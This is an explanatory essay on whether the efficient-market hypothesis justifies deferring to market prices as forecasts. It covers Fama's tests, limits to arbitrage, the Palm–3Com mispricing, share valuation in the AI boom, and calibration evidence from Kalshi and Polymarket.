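# The efficient-market hypothesis as a reason to defer to market prices

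## What the hypothesis says and how it became a reason to defer

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets reflect the information available about them, so no one can expect to beat the market after allowing for risk. Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist and 2013 Nobel laureate, published its best-known version in 1970. He drew advice for investors from it, above all that looking for patterns in past share prices is a waste of effort.

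Other people have since used the hypothesis for a different purpose, as a reason to defer to market prices. They argue that if thousands of well-paid traders have already weighed the evidence and their trading has set a price, an outsider who disagrees with that price is probably mistaken. The outsider should therefore adopt the market's estimate, or at least give it most of the weight. People defer to the prices of shares and of contracts that pay out on election results. In debates about AI, some defer to interest rates, which they read as a forecast of how soon the technology will transform the economy. Knowing whether a price is hard to beat is enough for an investor, but not for a forecaster, who needs to know whether it is right.

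### How information gets into a price

Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $50, and a trader reads trial results that make them worth $60 and starts buying. The owners willing to sell at $50 soon run out, the next ones want $51, and she and everyone else who has understood the results keep buying until the price nears $60 and there is nothing left to gain. Bad news pushes the price down, because owners sell and traders who own no shares can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later for less if the price falls as expected. These trades bring the news into the price, though none of the traders is trying to inform anyone. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* lists competition, fairly free entry and cheap information as the conditions this process needs.

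Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information. He sorted tests of the hypothesis by how much information "available" covers.

The weak form concerns only past prices. One test measured the correlation between successive daily price changes for the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, from about 1957 to 1962. The correlations averaged 0.026. Even a correlation of 0.06 would account for only 0.36% of the variation in the next day's change. Some rules for very frequent trading beat holding the stocks, but the exchange's minimum fees of about 0.1% per round trip eliminated the advantage.

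Under the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, and Fama's main example was the stock split. A split gives each owner more shares in the same company, so it adds no value by itself. But directors tend to split shares when they expect to pay higher dividends. Of 940 splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959, 672 were followed by dividend increases larger than the exchange's average. The shares outperformed the market before the split and matched it on average afterwards, although those with disappointing dividends fell behind. Buyers had, on average, predicted the dividends correctly by the end of the month of the split.

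The strong form says that prices also reflect private information, and Fama reported evidence against it. Specialists, the dealers who handled trading in particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange, could see customers' unfilled orders and apparently made monopoly profits from them.

Fama called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. In a much later interview, The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he dismissed the three labels, which he had coined to describe tests, not markets. He preferred to ask "who is it efficient for?" His answer was nearly everybody except company insiders and a very small fraction of professional investors. Efficiency in this sense depends on what a particular person knows, so anyone considering whether to defer has to judge it relative to their own knowledge.

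### The formal statement

Nobody can test whether prices "fully reflect" information without a rule for what the price ought to be. Fama's rule was:

E(pₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = [1 + E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ)] × pₜ

Here pₜ is today's price, Φₜ is the information available today, E is the expected value, and r is the fair return, meaning the return investors require for bearing the asset's risk. The expected next price is today's price plus the fair return. If the fair return is 8% a year, a $100 share should have an expected value of $108 in a year, counting dividends. If the available information implied an expected value of $115 instead, buyers would bid today's price up to about $106.50, where the expected return is 8% again. Over a day the fair return is tiny, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is very nearly today's price.

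It may seem odd that careful use of information should make prices jump about unpredictably. Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965) explains why it does. Thomas Delcey (2019), in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, sets out the steps. Take a futures contract, an agreement made now to buy wheat at a fixed price on a later date T. Assume that traders set the contract's price Y at the expected value of wheat on that date, given what they know:

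Yₜ = E(P_T | Φₜ)

Tomorrow they will do the same with tomorrow's information. So the price to expect tomorrow is:

E(Yₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = E[E(P_T | Φₜ₊₁) | Φₜ] = E(P_T | Φₜ) = Yₜ

The middle step is a standard law of probability. Anyone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow has reason to raise it now, so only news can move the price, and news is whatever today's information did not predict. Mathematicians call such a sequence of prices a martingale.

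The events themselves can still be easy to predict, as a commenter pointed out under *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row, a common rule of thumb puts the chance of heads on any later toss at 10/11, so a contract paying $1 if the eleventh toss is heads should cost about 91 cents. If the tenth toss is heads, the chance becomes 11/12 and the contract rises by 0.8 of a cent. If it is tails, the chance becomes 10/12 and the contract falls by 7.6 cents. A rise is ten times as likely as a fall but a tenth of the size, so the expected change in price is zero.

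Samuelson's proof assumes that traders estimate well and concludes that prices will be unpredictable. It cannot be used to show the converse, that unpredictable prices come from good estimates. In a passage that Delcey quotes, Samuelson himself warned that his result "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well."

### Two limits inside the theory

No one observes the fair return in Fama's equation. Suppose a group of shares earns 12% a year for decades when the best available model of risk puts the fair return at 8%. Investors may have underpriced the shares all that time, or the shares may have carried a risk that the model leaves out, and the extra 4% was the reward for bearing it. Any test of efficiency also tests a model of the fair return for risk, so if the test fails, the fault may lie in either. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, and because of it Fama's 1991 sequel,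 *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, states that "market efficiency per se is not testable."

By 1991 some studies estimated that up to 40% of the variation in share returns over two to ten years was predictable. Fama leaned towards a rational explanation, in which investors demand higher returns in some business conditions than in others, but he conceded that the tests did not establish it and probably never could. Neither critics nor defenders of a market price can therefore prove whether it was right. Anyone who uses a price as a forecast must also decide how much of it is payment for risk.

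The other limit concerns the traders who gather information. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) imagined an asset whose return has two parts, u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have not paid try to infer θ from the price. If the price revealed θ perfectly, traders would stop paying for what they could learn free. But once nobody paid, the price would contain no information and it would become worthwhile for someone to pay again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

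The model avoids this problem by adding noise. The supply of the asset varies at random, so traders who have not paid for information cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. People buy information until the advantage of having it just covers its cost. Grossman and Stiglitz called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their worked case, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n, where a measures traders' dislike of risk, c is the cost of information, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. With n = 1 and a × c = 0.05, the price fails to reveal about 10.5% of the variation. If information cost half as much, that share would fall to about 5%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because a noisier market leads more people to become informed, which exactly offsets the added noise.

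Fama accepted the point. He wrote that the extreme version of the hypothesis is "surely false" because information and trading cost money. He offered a weaker and more sensible version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. Pricing errors therefore survive when correcting them would cost more than it would earn, and they can be large where correction is expensive.

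### From a hard-to-beat price to a trusted one

The case for deference rests on four premises:

1. When a price is wrong, informed people can profit from the error.
2. Those people have the money to do so.
3. Their trades remove the error.
4. The person consulting the price knows nothing that those traders do not.

If all four hold, the price is the best estimate that person can get.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, trusted markets enough to propose a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and speculators would bet on which policies would reach them. His argument rests on who sets the price. Everyone, Hanson wrote, "is in essence invited to be paid to correct the current market price". The people who accept are sure enough of their beliefs to stake money on them, and "wise enough not to have lost too much money in previous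 bets". Unlike a committee, a market filters out bad forecasters, who lose their influence as they lose their money.

Hanson also cited evidence that betting markets had come closer than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections. Markets had also beaten Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight, though eight forecasts is a very small sample. Hanson conceded that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing between a price and a panel of experts.

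Scott Alexander's *Prediction Market FAQ*, on Astral Codex Ten, presents the argument as a dilemma in which either the market is at least as good as the best expert over the long run, or there is a way to get rich quick. If a market did consistently worse than the election forecaster Nate Silver, then when Silver gave the Democrats a 90% chance and the contract cost 30 cents, anyone could buy it and, on average, triple their money.

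A real flaw in a market's past prices is weak evidence that the market is making the same mistake today. Yudkowsky calls markets "anti-inductive" for this reason. In most of life, a pattern that has held for years is a reason to expect more of the same, but when everyone knows about a profitable pattern in a market, traders have already acted on it and removed the profit. If everybody expected a $10 share to reach $30, nobody would sell it for $10, and it would already be trading near $30.

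Yudkowsky (2017), better known for telling people to trust their own reasoning, makes the most forceful case for deferring to market prices in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. A $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because otherwise someone would have taken it. Similarly, trading firms offer physics PhDs fortunes to find mistakes in share prices. The firms pay by results and get feedback quickly, and no central authority can veto a correction. A trader who spots a systematic error of 1% stands to make a billion dollars, and the trades that earn the money also correct the error. Yudkowsky concluded that neither he nor his readers could predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months.

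But his praise applies only to the "short-term relative pricing of liquid financial assets", such as the price of one large American company's shares against another's over three months. It does not extend to the level of the whole stock market or to what any asset will be worth in ten years.

Jacques-Olivier Charron argues in *Inefficient Debate* (2017) that the debate over the hypothesis confuses two kinds of efficiency, which he calls technical and fundamental. Roughly, prices can be impossible to beat without being correct, and people infer the second from the first through an assumption that nobody tests. The weak point is the premise that trading removes pricing errors. Informed traders may leave a wrong price alone because they have no way to bet against it, or because the error might grow and ruin them before it shrinks. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage, and Robert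 Shiller and Richard Thaler have built much of their case against share prices on the errors that can survive because of them.

After the financial crisis, the economist William Easterly argued from the hypothesis that economists had "correctly predicted that we would not be able to predict it", because anyone able to foresee a crash could have beaten the market (quoted in Econlib, 2009). According to the Econlib post, however, some people had done so by heeding the warnings, selling their shares and not buying houses to resell in 2005. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since among thousands of forecasters, a few will be right by luck. A more serious problem is that Easterly assumes anyone who foresees a fall in price can make money from it, which is mostly untrue for houses.

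### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

*Inadequate Equilibria* offers a narrower rule, whose first step is to ask who could profit from a mistake. Yudkowsky calls a price efficient relative to a person when that person cannot predict its average movement. Microsoft's share price is efficient relative to almost everyone. Traders buy the shares when they are too cheap and sell them short when they are too expensive, which removes both kinds of error.

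Houses are different, because nobody can borrow the house at a particular address, sell it, and buy it back after the crash. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices there can only go up, and 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local oil business to collapse. The managers can do little except decline to buy. The optimists bid against one another until the less eager half give up, and the rest set the price. Well-informed people know the price is too high but cannot profit from knowing it, so the price is inexploitable but not efficient.

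Prices in Boomville err only on the high side, because many investors would want to buy an obviously underpriced house. Where buying is easy and short selling is impossible, an outsider can still learn from the price, but it is better evidence of the most a thing could be worth than of what it is worth.

Fees and betting limits can also keep a price wrong. At one point in the 2016 US presidential race, Yudkowsky found Hillary Clinton's chance of winning priced at 60% on PredictIt, an American prediction market, and at 80% on Betfair, a larger international one, so at least one price was wrong. In principle, a trader could have bought Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Donald Trump on Betfair for 20 cents, and collected $1 whichever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each position at $850, so nobody could make enough from the gap to close it.

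Yudkowsky calls an institution, which usually has no price, "adequate" if it has already taken the obvious opportunities to do good at low cost. His example of a failure is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. In his account, traders who agreed had already marked down Japanese shares, so trading on that belief would no longer make money. The bank's governors, who alone could fix the policy, earned no bonus if the economy grew. Share prices could therefore be efficient while the policy was bad. The bank later reversed its policy, and real growth of 2.3% followed. One growth figure is weak evidence about monetary policy, and Yudkowsky admits he picked the example because it suits him, but his reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on the example.

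### Deferring in part

A forecaster rarely has to choose between the price and a private estimate. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year might cost 30 cents, which implies a probability of 30%. A forecaster who has studied the bill without looking at the price might put the chance at 45%.

One way to combine the two probabilities is to take a weighted average of their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The market's 30% becomes −0.847 and the forecaster's 45% becomes −0.201. Giving the market 80% of the weight yields 0.8 × (−0.847) + 0.2 × (−0.201) = −0.718, which converts back to about 33%. A market weight of 50% gives about 37%, and a market weight of 95% gives about 31%.

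A plain average would also have given 33% here. The two methods give different results when one of the numbers is extreme. If the market stood at 1% and the forecaster at 20%, the same 80:20 weighting would give 4.8% with a plain average and 1.9% with log-odds. This is because log-odds measure proportional changes in the odds, and going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them.

Someone who settles on 33% still disagrees with the market, but hardly enough to trade on. The expected gain is about 3 cents on a 30-cent contract, and a 10% fee on winnings would cut it to less than a cent.

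How much weight the market deserves depends on how well the four premises hold in each case. Eighty per cent may be too little if many people trade the contract, betting on either side is cheap, the answer will come soon, and the forecaster has read only the same news as everyone else, but too much if few people have a reason to correct a wrong price. *Against prediction markets* points out that correcting a price has to earn the trader enough to justify the time and fees. *Prediction Markets and Law* (2009), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists questions on which such markets can be expected to do badly: those that depend on secrets or one person's whim, those about which people know little, and those about unlikely catastrophes.

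A forecaster's own estimate doesn't become more reliable because the market is poor. If the bill depends on one senator's mood, the price and the estimate may be equally worthless, and the weight taken from the market should go to something else, such as how often similar bills have passed. The forecaster deserves more weight if they know something the traders don't, as a member of the senator's staff might, or if they have done better than the market in past disagreements. The estimate must also be independent of the price. A forecaster who moved from 55% to 45% after seeing the price has already deferred to it, and applying the 80% weight to that figure would count the market twice.

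## Are share prices right, or only hard to beat?

The shares of large American companies come closer than most assets to meeting the four premises behind deference. Thousands of professionals trade them, and both buying and short selling are cheap. Economists have also tested their prices for decades. In his Nobel lecture, published in Chicago Booth Review, the University of Chicago behavioural economist Richard Thaler divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first, "no free lunch", is that nobody can predict share prices well enough to earn more than the fair return for the risk. The second, "the price is right", is that a share's price equals its intrinsic value, roughly what the company's future payments to shareholders are worth today.

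Deferring to market prices requires that they be right, not just hard to beat. In a debate with the economist Burton Malkiel, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Thaler said defenders of efficient markets commit a logical fallacy by treating the two claims as one. In a debate with Fama hosted by Chicago Booth Review, he said that his two-year-old granddaughter's movements are also unpredictable, but nobody thinks a model of rational behaviour explains them.

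### The evidence that there is no free lunch

Fama's evidence on stock splits came from a 1969 study that he wrote with Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll. For each share, they estimated how its monthly return usually moved with the market and subtracted the return this predicted from its actual return. They then lined up the 940 splits by the month in which each occurred, averaged the leftover returns for each month before and after, and added them up. The total climbed by more than 30 percentage points in the 29 months before the split. Fama reported that it moved by less than a tenth of a point in the year after. But David Ikenberry and colleagues found in 1996 that shares that split between 1975 and 1990 beat comparable ones by about 8% over the following year.

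Mutual funds, which pool investors' money and pay a manager to choose shares, offer a more direct test. Jensen (1968) examined 115 of them over the years 1945–1964, using a measure now known as Jensen's alpha:

α = (fund return − safe return) − β × (market return − safe return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which a fund tends to move when the market moves by 1%. If Treasury bills pay 3% and the market earns 10%, a fund with a beta of 0.8 should earn 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6%. If it earns 7.5%, its alpha is −1.1%, which was the average alpha in Jensen's sample after expenses. Before expenses, the average was still about −0.4%, and Jensen found very little evidence that any single fund had done better than luck would explain.

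S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has made a similar comparison since 2002. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed large-company funds did worse than the index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that in the past 25 years there were only three in which most such funds beat the index. These figures count funds that closed or merged as failures, because leaving them out would make active funds look better than they were.

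Funds that do beat their peers rarely keep doing so. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of large-company funds that began in the top half stayed there for five years. If a coin toss decided each year's ranking, 6.25% would have. S&P earns fees from index funds, so it has an interest in these results. But the independent research firm Morningstar also finds that about three-quarters of active funds trail passive ones over ten years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

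This is weaker evidence about prices than it looks. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return, whether or not prices are sensible. Professionals could still beat the average at the expense of amateurs, but few seem to. Even before fees, 67% of institutional large-company accounts trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

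Some managers may nevertheless be finding real pricing errors. Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measured skill by the dollars a fund extracts from the market instead of its percentage return. The average fund extracted about $2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. Investors notice good managers and send them more money, which makes their skill harder to see in percentage returns. A manager who can find $10 million of mispricing a year adds 10% to the return of a $100 million fund, but only 1% to that of a $1 billion fund, where a 1% fee would cancel the gain.

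Company insiders can also find errors in share prices, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, but an outsider cannot do the same without their information.

### Do prices move too much?

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama, tested the second claim in 1981. He calculated what American shares would have been worth in each year since 1871 to someone who knew every dividend that companies would later pay:

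p*ₜ = Dₜ₊₁/(1 + r) + Dₜ₊₂/(1 + r)² + …

D is the dividend and r is the discount rate, the annual return investors require. Shiller held r constant. If the actual price p is the best available forecast of p*, then p* = p + u, where u is a forecasting error unrelated to p. Then Var(p*) = Var(p) + Var(u), so the price should vary less than p*. Good temperature forecasts vary less than actual temperatures for the same reason.

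Shiller found the reverse. After he removed inflation and long-run growth, prices varied five to thirteen times as much as p*, depending on the index. Even the dividend cuts of the Great Depression barely moved p*, because they lasted only a few years.

Fama replies that r isn't constant, because investors demand higher returns in bad times. Small changes in r can move prices a lot. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, the price is D/(r − g), so a share expected to pay $4 next year, with growth of 2% and a required return of 6%, is worth $100. If investors start to require 7%, it is worth $80, even though dividend forecasts haven't changed. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton added a statistical objection in 1986, which was that managers smooth dividends, and under some smoothing policies a rational market would break Shiller's rule.

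Investors may be rational, as these replies argue, but that doesn't make the share price a forecast of dividends. Someone who sees the market fall by 20% can't tell from the price whether traders expect lower profits or want a higher return for the same expected profits. In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 25% between a Thursday and the following Monday. Thaler saw no news that could explain the fall. Fama answered that people were talking about a possible recession, which never came. If fear of a recession caused the fall, then the fall was a poor guide to what followed, however reasonable it was at the time.

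Thaler likes to quote a looser standard from the economist Fischer Black, who called a market efficient if its prices were within a factor of two of value. By that standard, a $100 share could be worth anything from $50 to $200. Fama responded that Black "said lots of crazy things".

### Past losers and past winners

Most early evidence against the hypothesis consisted of patterns that researchers had found by accident, but Thaler and Werner De Bondt wanted to predict one. Psychologists had found that people make extreme forecasts from flimsy evidence, so in 1985 the two tested whether investors overreact to companies' past fortunes. They ranked shares on the New York Stock Exchange by their returns over three to five years, picked the most extreme winners and losers (35 of each in some tests), and followed both groups for the same length of time. In the five-year test, the losers then beat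 the market by 46% and the winners trailed it by 19%.

The losers may have earned more because they were riskier, although by beta, the standard measure of risk at the time, the winners were the riskier group. A follow-up found that the losers had a beta of 1.39 in months when the market rose and 0.88 when it fell, so they tended to gain more than the market in good months and lose less in bad ones. But beta may miss some other danger in owning unpopular companies. Fama points out that a closely related strategy, buying cheap shares and shorting expensive ones, turned out to be highly volatile, which is consistent with the extra return being a reward for risk. The dispute is another example of the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama calls it "unresolvable". Thaler agrees that nobody can prove the risk explanation.

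By the late 1990s researchers had published dozens of such patterns, known as anomalies. In 1998 Fama argued that overreaction was about as common as underreaction, as would be expected by chance, and that most long-term anomalies shrank or vanished after reasonable changes in method. His argument is a good reason to distrust any one anomaly, though some have held up despite these objections. In the debate with Thaler, Fama admitted that momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning for some months, "gives me the biggest problems of all". Momentum could be a reward for risk, but the risk would have to change too quickly for any model he could build.

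In a 2016 paper, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 published anomalies. Compared with the period each original study covered, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. An anomaly that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn 7.4% between then and publication, and 4.2% afterwards. Some or all of the first drop may be luck in the original data. The further drop after publication seems to come from traders who had read the papers. If the extra return had been a fair reward for risk, publicity should not have reduced it much, so the decline suggests that many prices were wrong until the research came out. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning that a past error is weak evidence of a present one.

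### Palm and 3Com

One case avoids the argument about risk almost entirely. On 2 March 2000, near the peak of the internet boom, the computer-network company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share was thus a claim on 1.525 Palm shares and on everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, worked out what the closing prices implied:

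| | Per 3Com share |
|---|---|
| Palm shares due to the owner (1.525 × $95.06) | $144.97 |
| Actual price of 3Com | $81.81 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com | −$63.16 |

The last figure values the rest of 3Com at about −$22 billion in total, even though that business was profitable and shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares. Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted more than two months.

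On paper, a trader could easily profit by buying one 3Com share and shorting 1.525 Palm shares, which would leave $63.16 in cash. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader would return them to the lender and keep the rest of 3Com for nothing. But a short seller must first borrow the shares, and few were available. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the supply had generally agreed not to lend at first. Individual investors owned many of the other shares, and their shares rarely reach the lending market. Traders could also bet against Palm with options, contracts whose value depends on a share's later price. In mid-March, a set of options equivalent to shorting Palm until November implied a price of $39.12 a share, when the share cost $55.25. Lamont and Thaler calculated that borrowing would have had to cost 147% a year to account for the difference.

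Investors therefore could not exploit Palm's price, just as they could not exploit a house price in Boomville. Lamont and Thaler concluded that the no-free-lunch claim was intact but that the claim that prices are right had taken "another beating".

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute the second half of that verdict. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers at annual rates of about 25% in April and 50% after early May, but 3Com could not lend the Palm shares it held. If a $100 Palm share earns $28 in lending fees before the hand-out, an identical share held by 3Com is worth only $72. The hand-out might also have fallen through. In 30% of 84 comparable cases, the two prices never converged.

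This explains much of the gap, but somebody had to own Palm shares without lending them out, because every borrowed share ends up with another buyer. Cherkes and colleagues show that such an owner could have been rational on 21 March if they saw a 30% chance that the plan would fail and expected failure to destroy 57% of 3Com's value, including its Palm shares. They concede that an outside observer may not find those beliefs reasonable. Even on their account, part of Palm's price reflected income from lending the shares, so the price was a bad estimate of what Palm's business was worth.

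It is harder to say how much the case proves about other shares. Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000. Six of them, all involving technology companies, produced a clearly negative value for the rest of the parent company. Thaler also describes a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA that owned no Cuban assets. When President Obama announced that he would ease relations with Cuba, the fund's shares rose from 10–15% below the value of its holdings to 70% above.

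Fama calls these cases "curiosity items". Thaler replies that they are among the few shares whose correct price anyone can check, and that if the market misprices these, it may do no better with shares that are harder to value. However, Lamont and Thaler acknowledge that Palm was unusually difficult to short, whereas most large companies' shares are easy to borrow for shorting. Palm shows how wrong a price can be when pessimists cannot bet against a share, but it gives no reason to expect an error of that size in Microsoft's price.

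### Why informed traders may not correct a price

Cheap borrowing removes only one obstacle. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described another in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The traders who correct prices mostly use other people's money, and those people judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund with $100 million shorts $50 million of shares that it rightly believes are worth half their price. If the shares double before they fall, the fund has lost $50 million. Its clients see they have lost half their money and ask for the rest. To repay them, the fund must buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further. So the traders best able to correct an error may have to stop when it is largest, and may even make it worse.

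Something close to this happened in the internet boom. Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, had avoided technology shares because it considered them overpriced, and it lost clients as those shares rose. Robertson announced its closure on 30 March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq, the main index of technology shares, had peaked. Many funds cannot bet against shares they consider overpriced. Lamont and Thaler cite research showing that only about 30% of mutual funds were allowed to sell short and only 2% did.

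A wrong price is most likely to last when nobody knows how soon it will correct. A trader who expects a bad earnings report next week risks a week of losses, while one who thinks the whole market is too high may have to wait for years.

### Single companies and the whole market

Paul Samuelson thought that share prices are fairly accurate relative to one another but can be too high or too low overall for long periods. Economists call this Samuelson's dictum. A trader who thinks Ford is too expensive compared with General Motors can short Ford and buy General Motors, so that a general rise or fall in share prices largely cancels out. Someone who shorts the whole market has no comparable asset to buy as a hedge, so they bear the full loss if prices keep rising before they fall.

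In 2005, Jeeman Jung and Shiller tested Samuelson's dictum that the market prices individual shares more efficiently than it prices the market as a whole. If prices reflect good forecasts, a company whose price is high relative to its dividend should go on to raise its dividends faster. They took the 49 American companies with continuous records since 1926 and compared each one's ratio of dividend to price with its dividend growth over the following decades. High prices tended to predict faster dividend growth for individual companies, but not for the 49 combined.

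Companies that survive for 75 years are an unusual sample. The changing discount rates that Fama describes would also produce this pattern in a rational market, since a change in investors' appetite for risk moves all shares together and largely cancels out in a comparison between two companies. Whichever explanation is right, a forecaster can learn more about two companies' future dividends from the gap between their valuations than about dividends in general from the level of the whole market.

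### The argument over AI shares

In 2026, investors disagree about whether AI companies' shares are in a bubble. Those who think so point to prices that are high compared with current profits, and to spending on data centres that may never pay for itself. Others reply that profits are growing quickly and that the technology could justify even higher prices. The S&P 500 rose by 10% in the first half of the year despite a poor first quarter, and Ganti and colleagues credit strong company earnings. That has not settled the disagreement, because those earnings might be the start of a long boom or its peak.

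The formula for a growing dividend shows why the prices themselves cannot decide it. Imagine an AI company whose shares cost $31.25 for every $1 of next year's dividend. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Required return | Dividend growth | Value per $1 of dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is very uncertain | 8% | 0% or 6%, equally likely | $31.25 |
| Investors accept a lower return | 6.2% | 3% | $31.25 |
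| The shares are in a bubble | 8% | 3% | $20 |

In the first account, the share is worth $12.50 if growth is zero and $50 if it is 6%, which average $31.25. Expected growth is still 3%, but uncertainty raises the share's value by more than half, because fast growth adds more than slow growth takes away. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this reasoning in 2006 to argue that internet shares in the late 1990s might not have been overpriced. If growth turns out to be zero, the share falls by 60%, even though the people who bought it at $31.25 made no mistake. Neither a crash nor a further rise would therefore prove whether there had been a bubble. When Thaler asked whether the internet boom had misallocated resources, Fama answered, "In hindsight, it was. In foresight, not necessarily."

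The largest AI companies' shares are easy to borrow, so short sellers mostly don't face the obstacle that protected Palm's price. They can still lose money by betting too early, and that risk grows with the number of AI companies they bet against at once. A trader who thinks one chipmaker is overpriced can buy a rival's shares as a hedge, but a trader who thinks the whole industry is overpriced has much less protection. Pessimists therefore have less power to correct the price of AI shares as a group than the price of any one of them.

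## When a prediction-market price can be read as a probability

Prediction-market contracts end up worth either $1 or nothing, so anyone can compare past prices with what happened. Nobody ever learns what a share was really worth, which is one reason arguments over share prices last for decades. Most of the recent evidence on prediction markets comes from two exchanges: Kalshi, which has held a US federal licence since 2020, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

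If we ignore risk, fees and the wait for the payout, a trader who thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening will pay up to 40 cents for a "yes" contract, which pays $1 if it happens. Above that price she prefers "no", which pays $1 if it doesn't. If all traders agreed, the price would equal their shared probability, which is why people call a 40-cent price a market-implied probability of 40%. But traders disagree, so it isn't obvious whose probability the price represents.

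### Whose belief is the price?

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that a price may reveal very little. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) summarises his model, in which traders ignore risk and stake their whole budget on the side they favour. A dollar buys 1/p "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − p) "no" contracts, where p is the price of "yes". Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", so if all traders have the same budget, the numbers balance only when a fraction p of them buy "yes".

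A price of 30 cents then means only that 30% of traders put the chance above 30%. If that group is certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under 30%, the average belief is about 51%. If the group is barely above 30% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the average is about 9%. For a price of p dollars, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p².

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz gave a more reassuring answer the same year, using a model in which traders bet more the further their beliefs are from the price. The traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution. At price p, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q will buy w(q − p)/[p(1 − p)] contracts, where a negative number means buying "no". These orders cancel out when p equals the wealth-weighted average of q, so if rich and poor traders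 have similar beliefs, the price is the average belief. With other attitudes to risk, the price doesn't exactly equal the average belief, but they found that the gap was usually small.

A price can measure traders' beliefs perfectly and still be inaccurate, because the traders can be wrong. It is therefore more useful for a forecaster to know whether prices are calibrated, meaning that events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time.

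### The record on Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, covering 46,282 contracts in their last ten days of trading. Higher-priced contracts won more often, roughly in line with their prices, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often, a pattern long known in horse racing as the favourite-longshot bias. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost buyers more than 60% of their money after fees, while those above 50 cents earned small profits.

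A price can be a fairly good forecast even when the contract is a bad bet. If contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is only two percentage points too high. That error hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether an event is likely, but it matters a great deal to someone preparing for a rare disaster, because the price overstates the risk by two-thirds.

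The size of the bias depends on how researchers count. Jonathan Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, used 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, a loss of only 16%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, averaged the returns on 588 million Polymarket trades in three ways:

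| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

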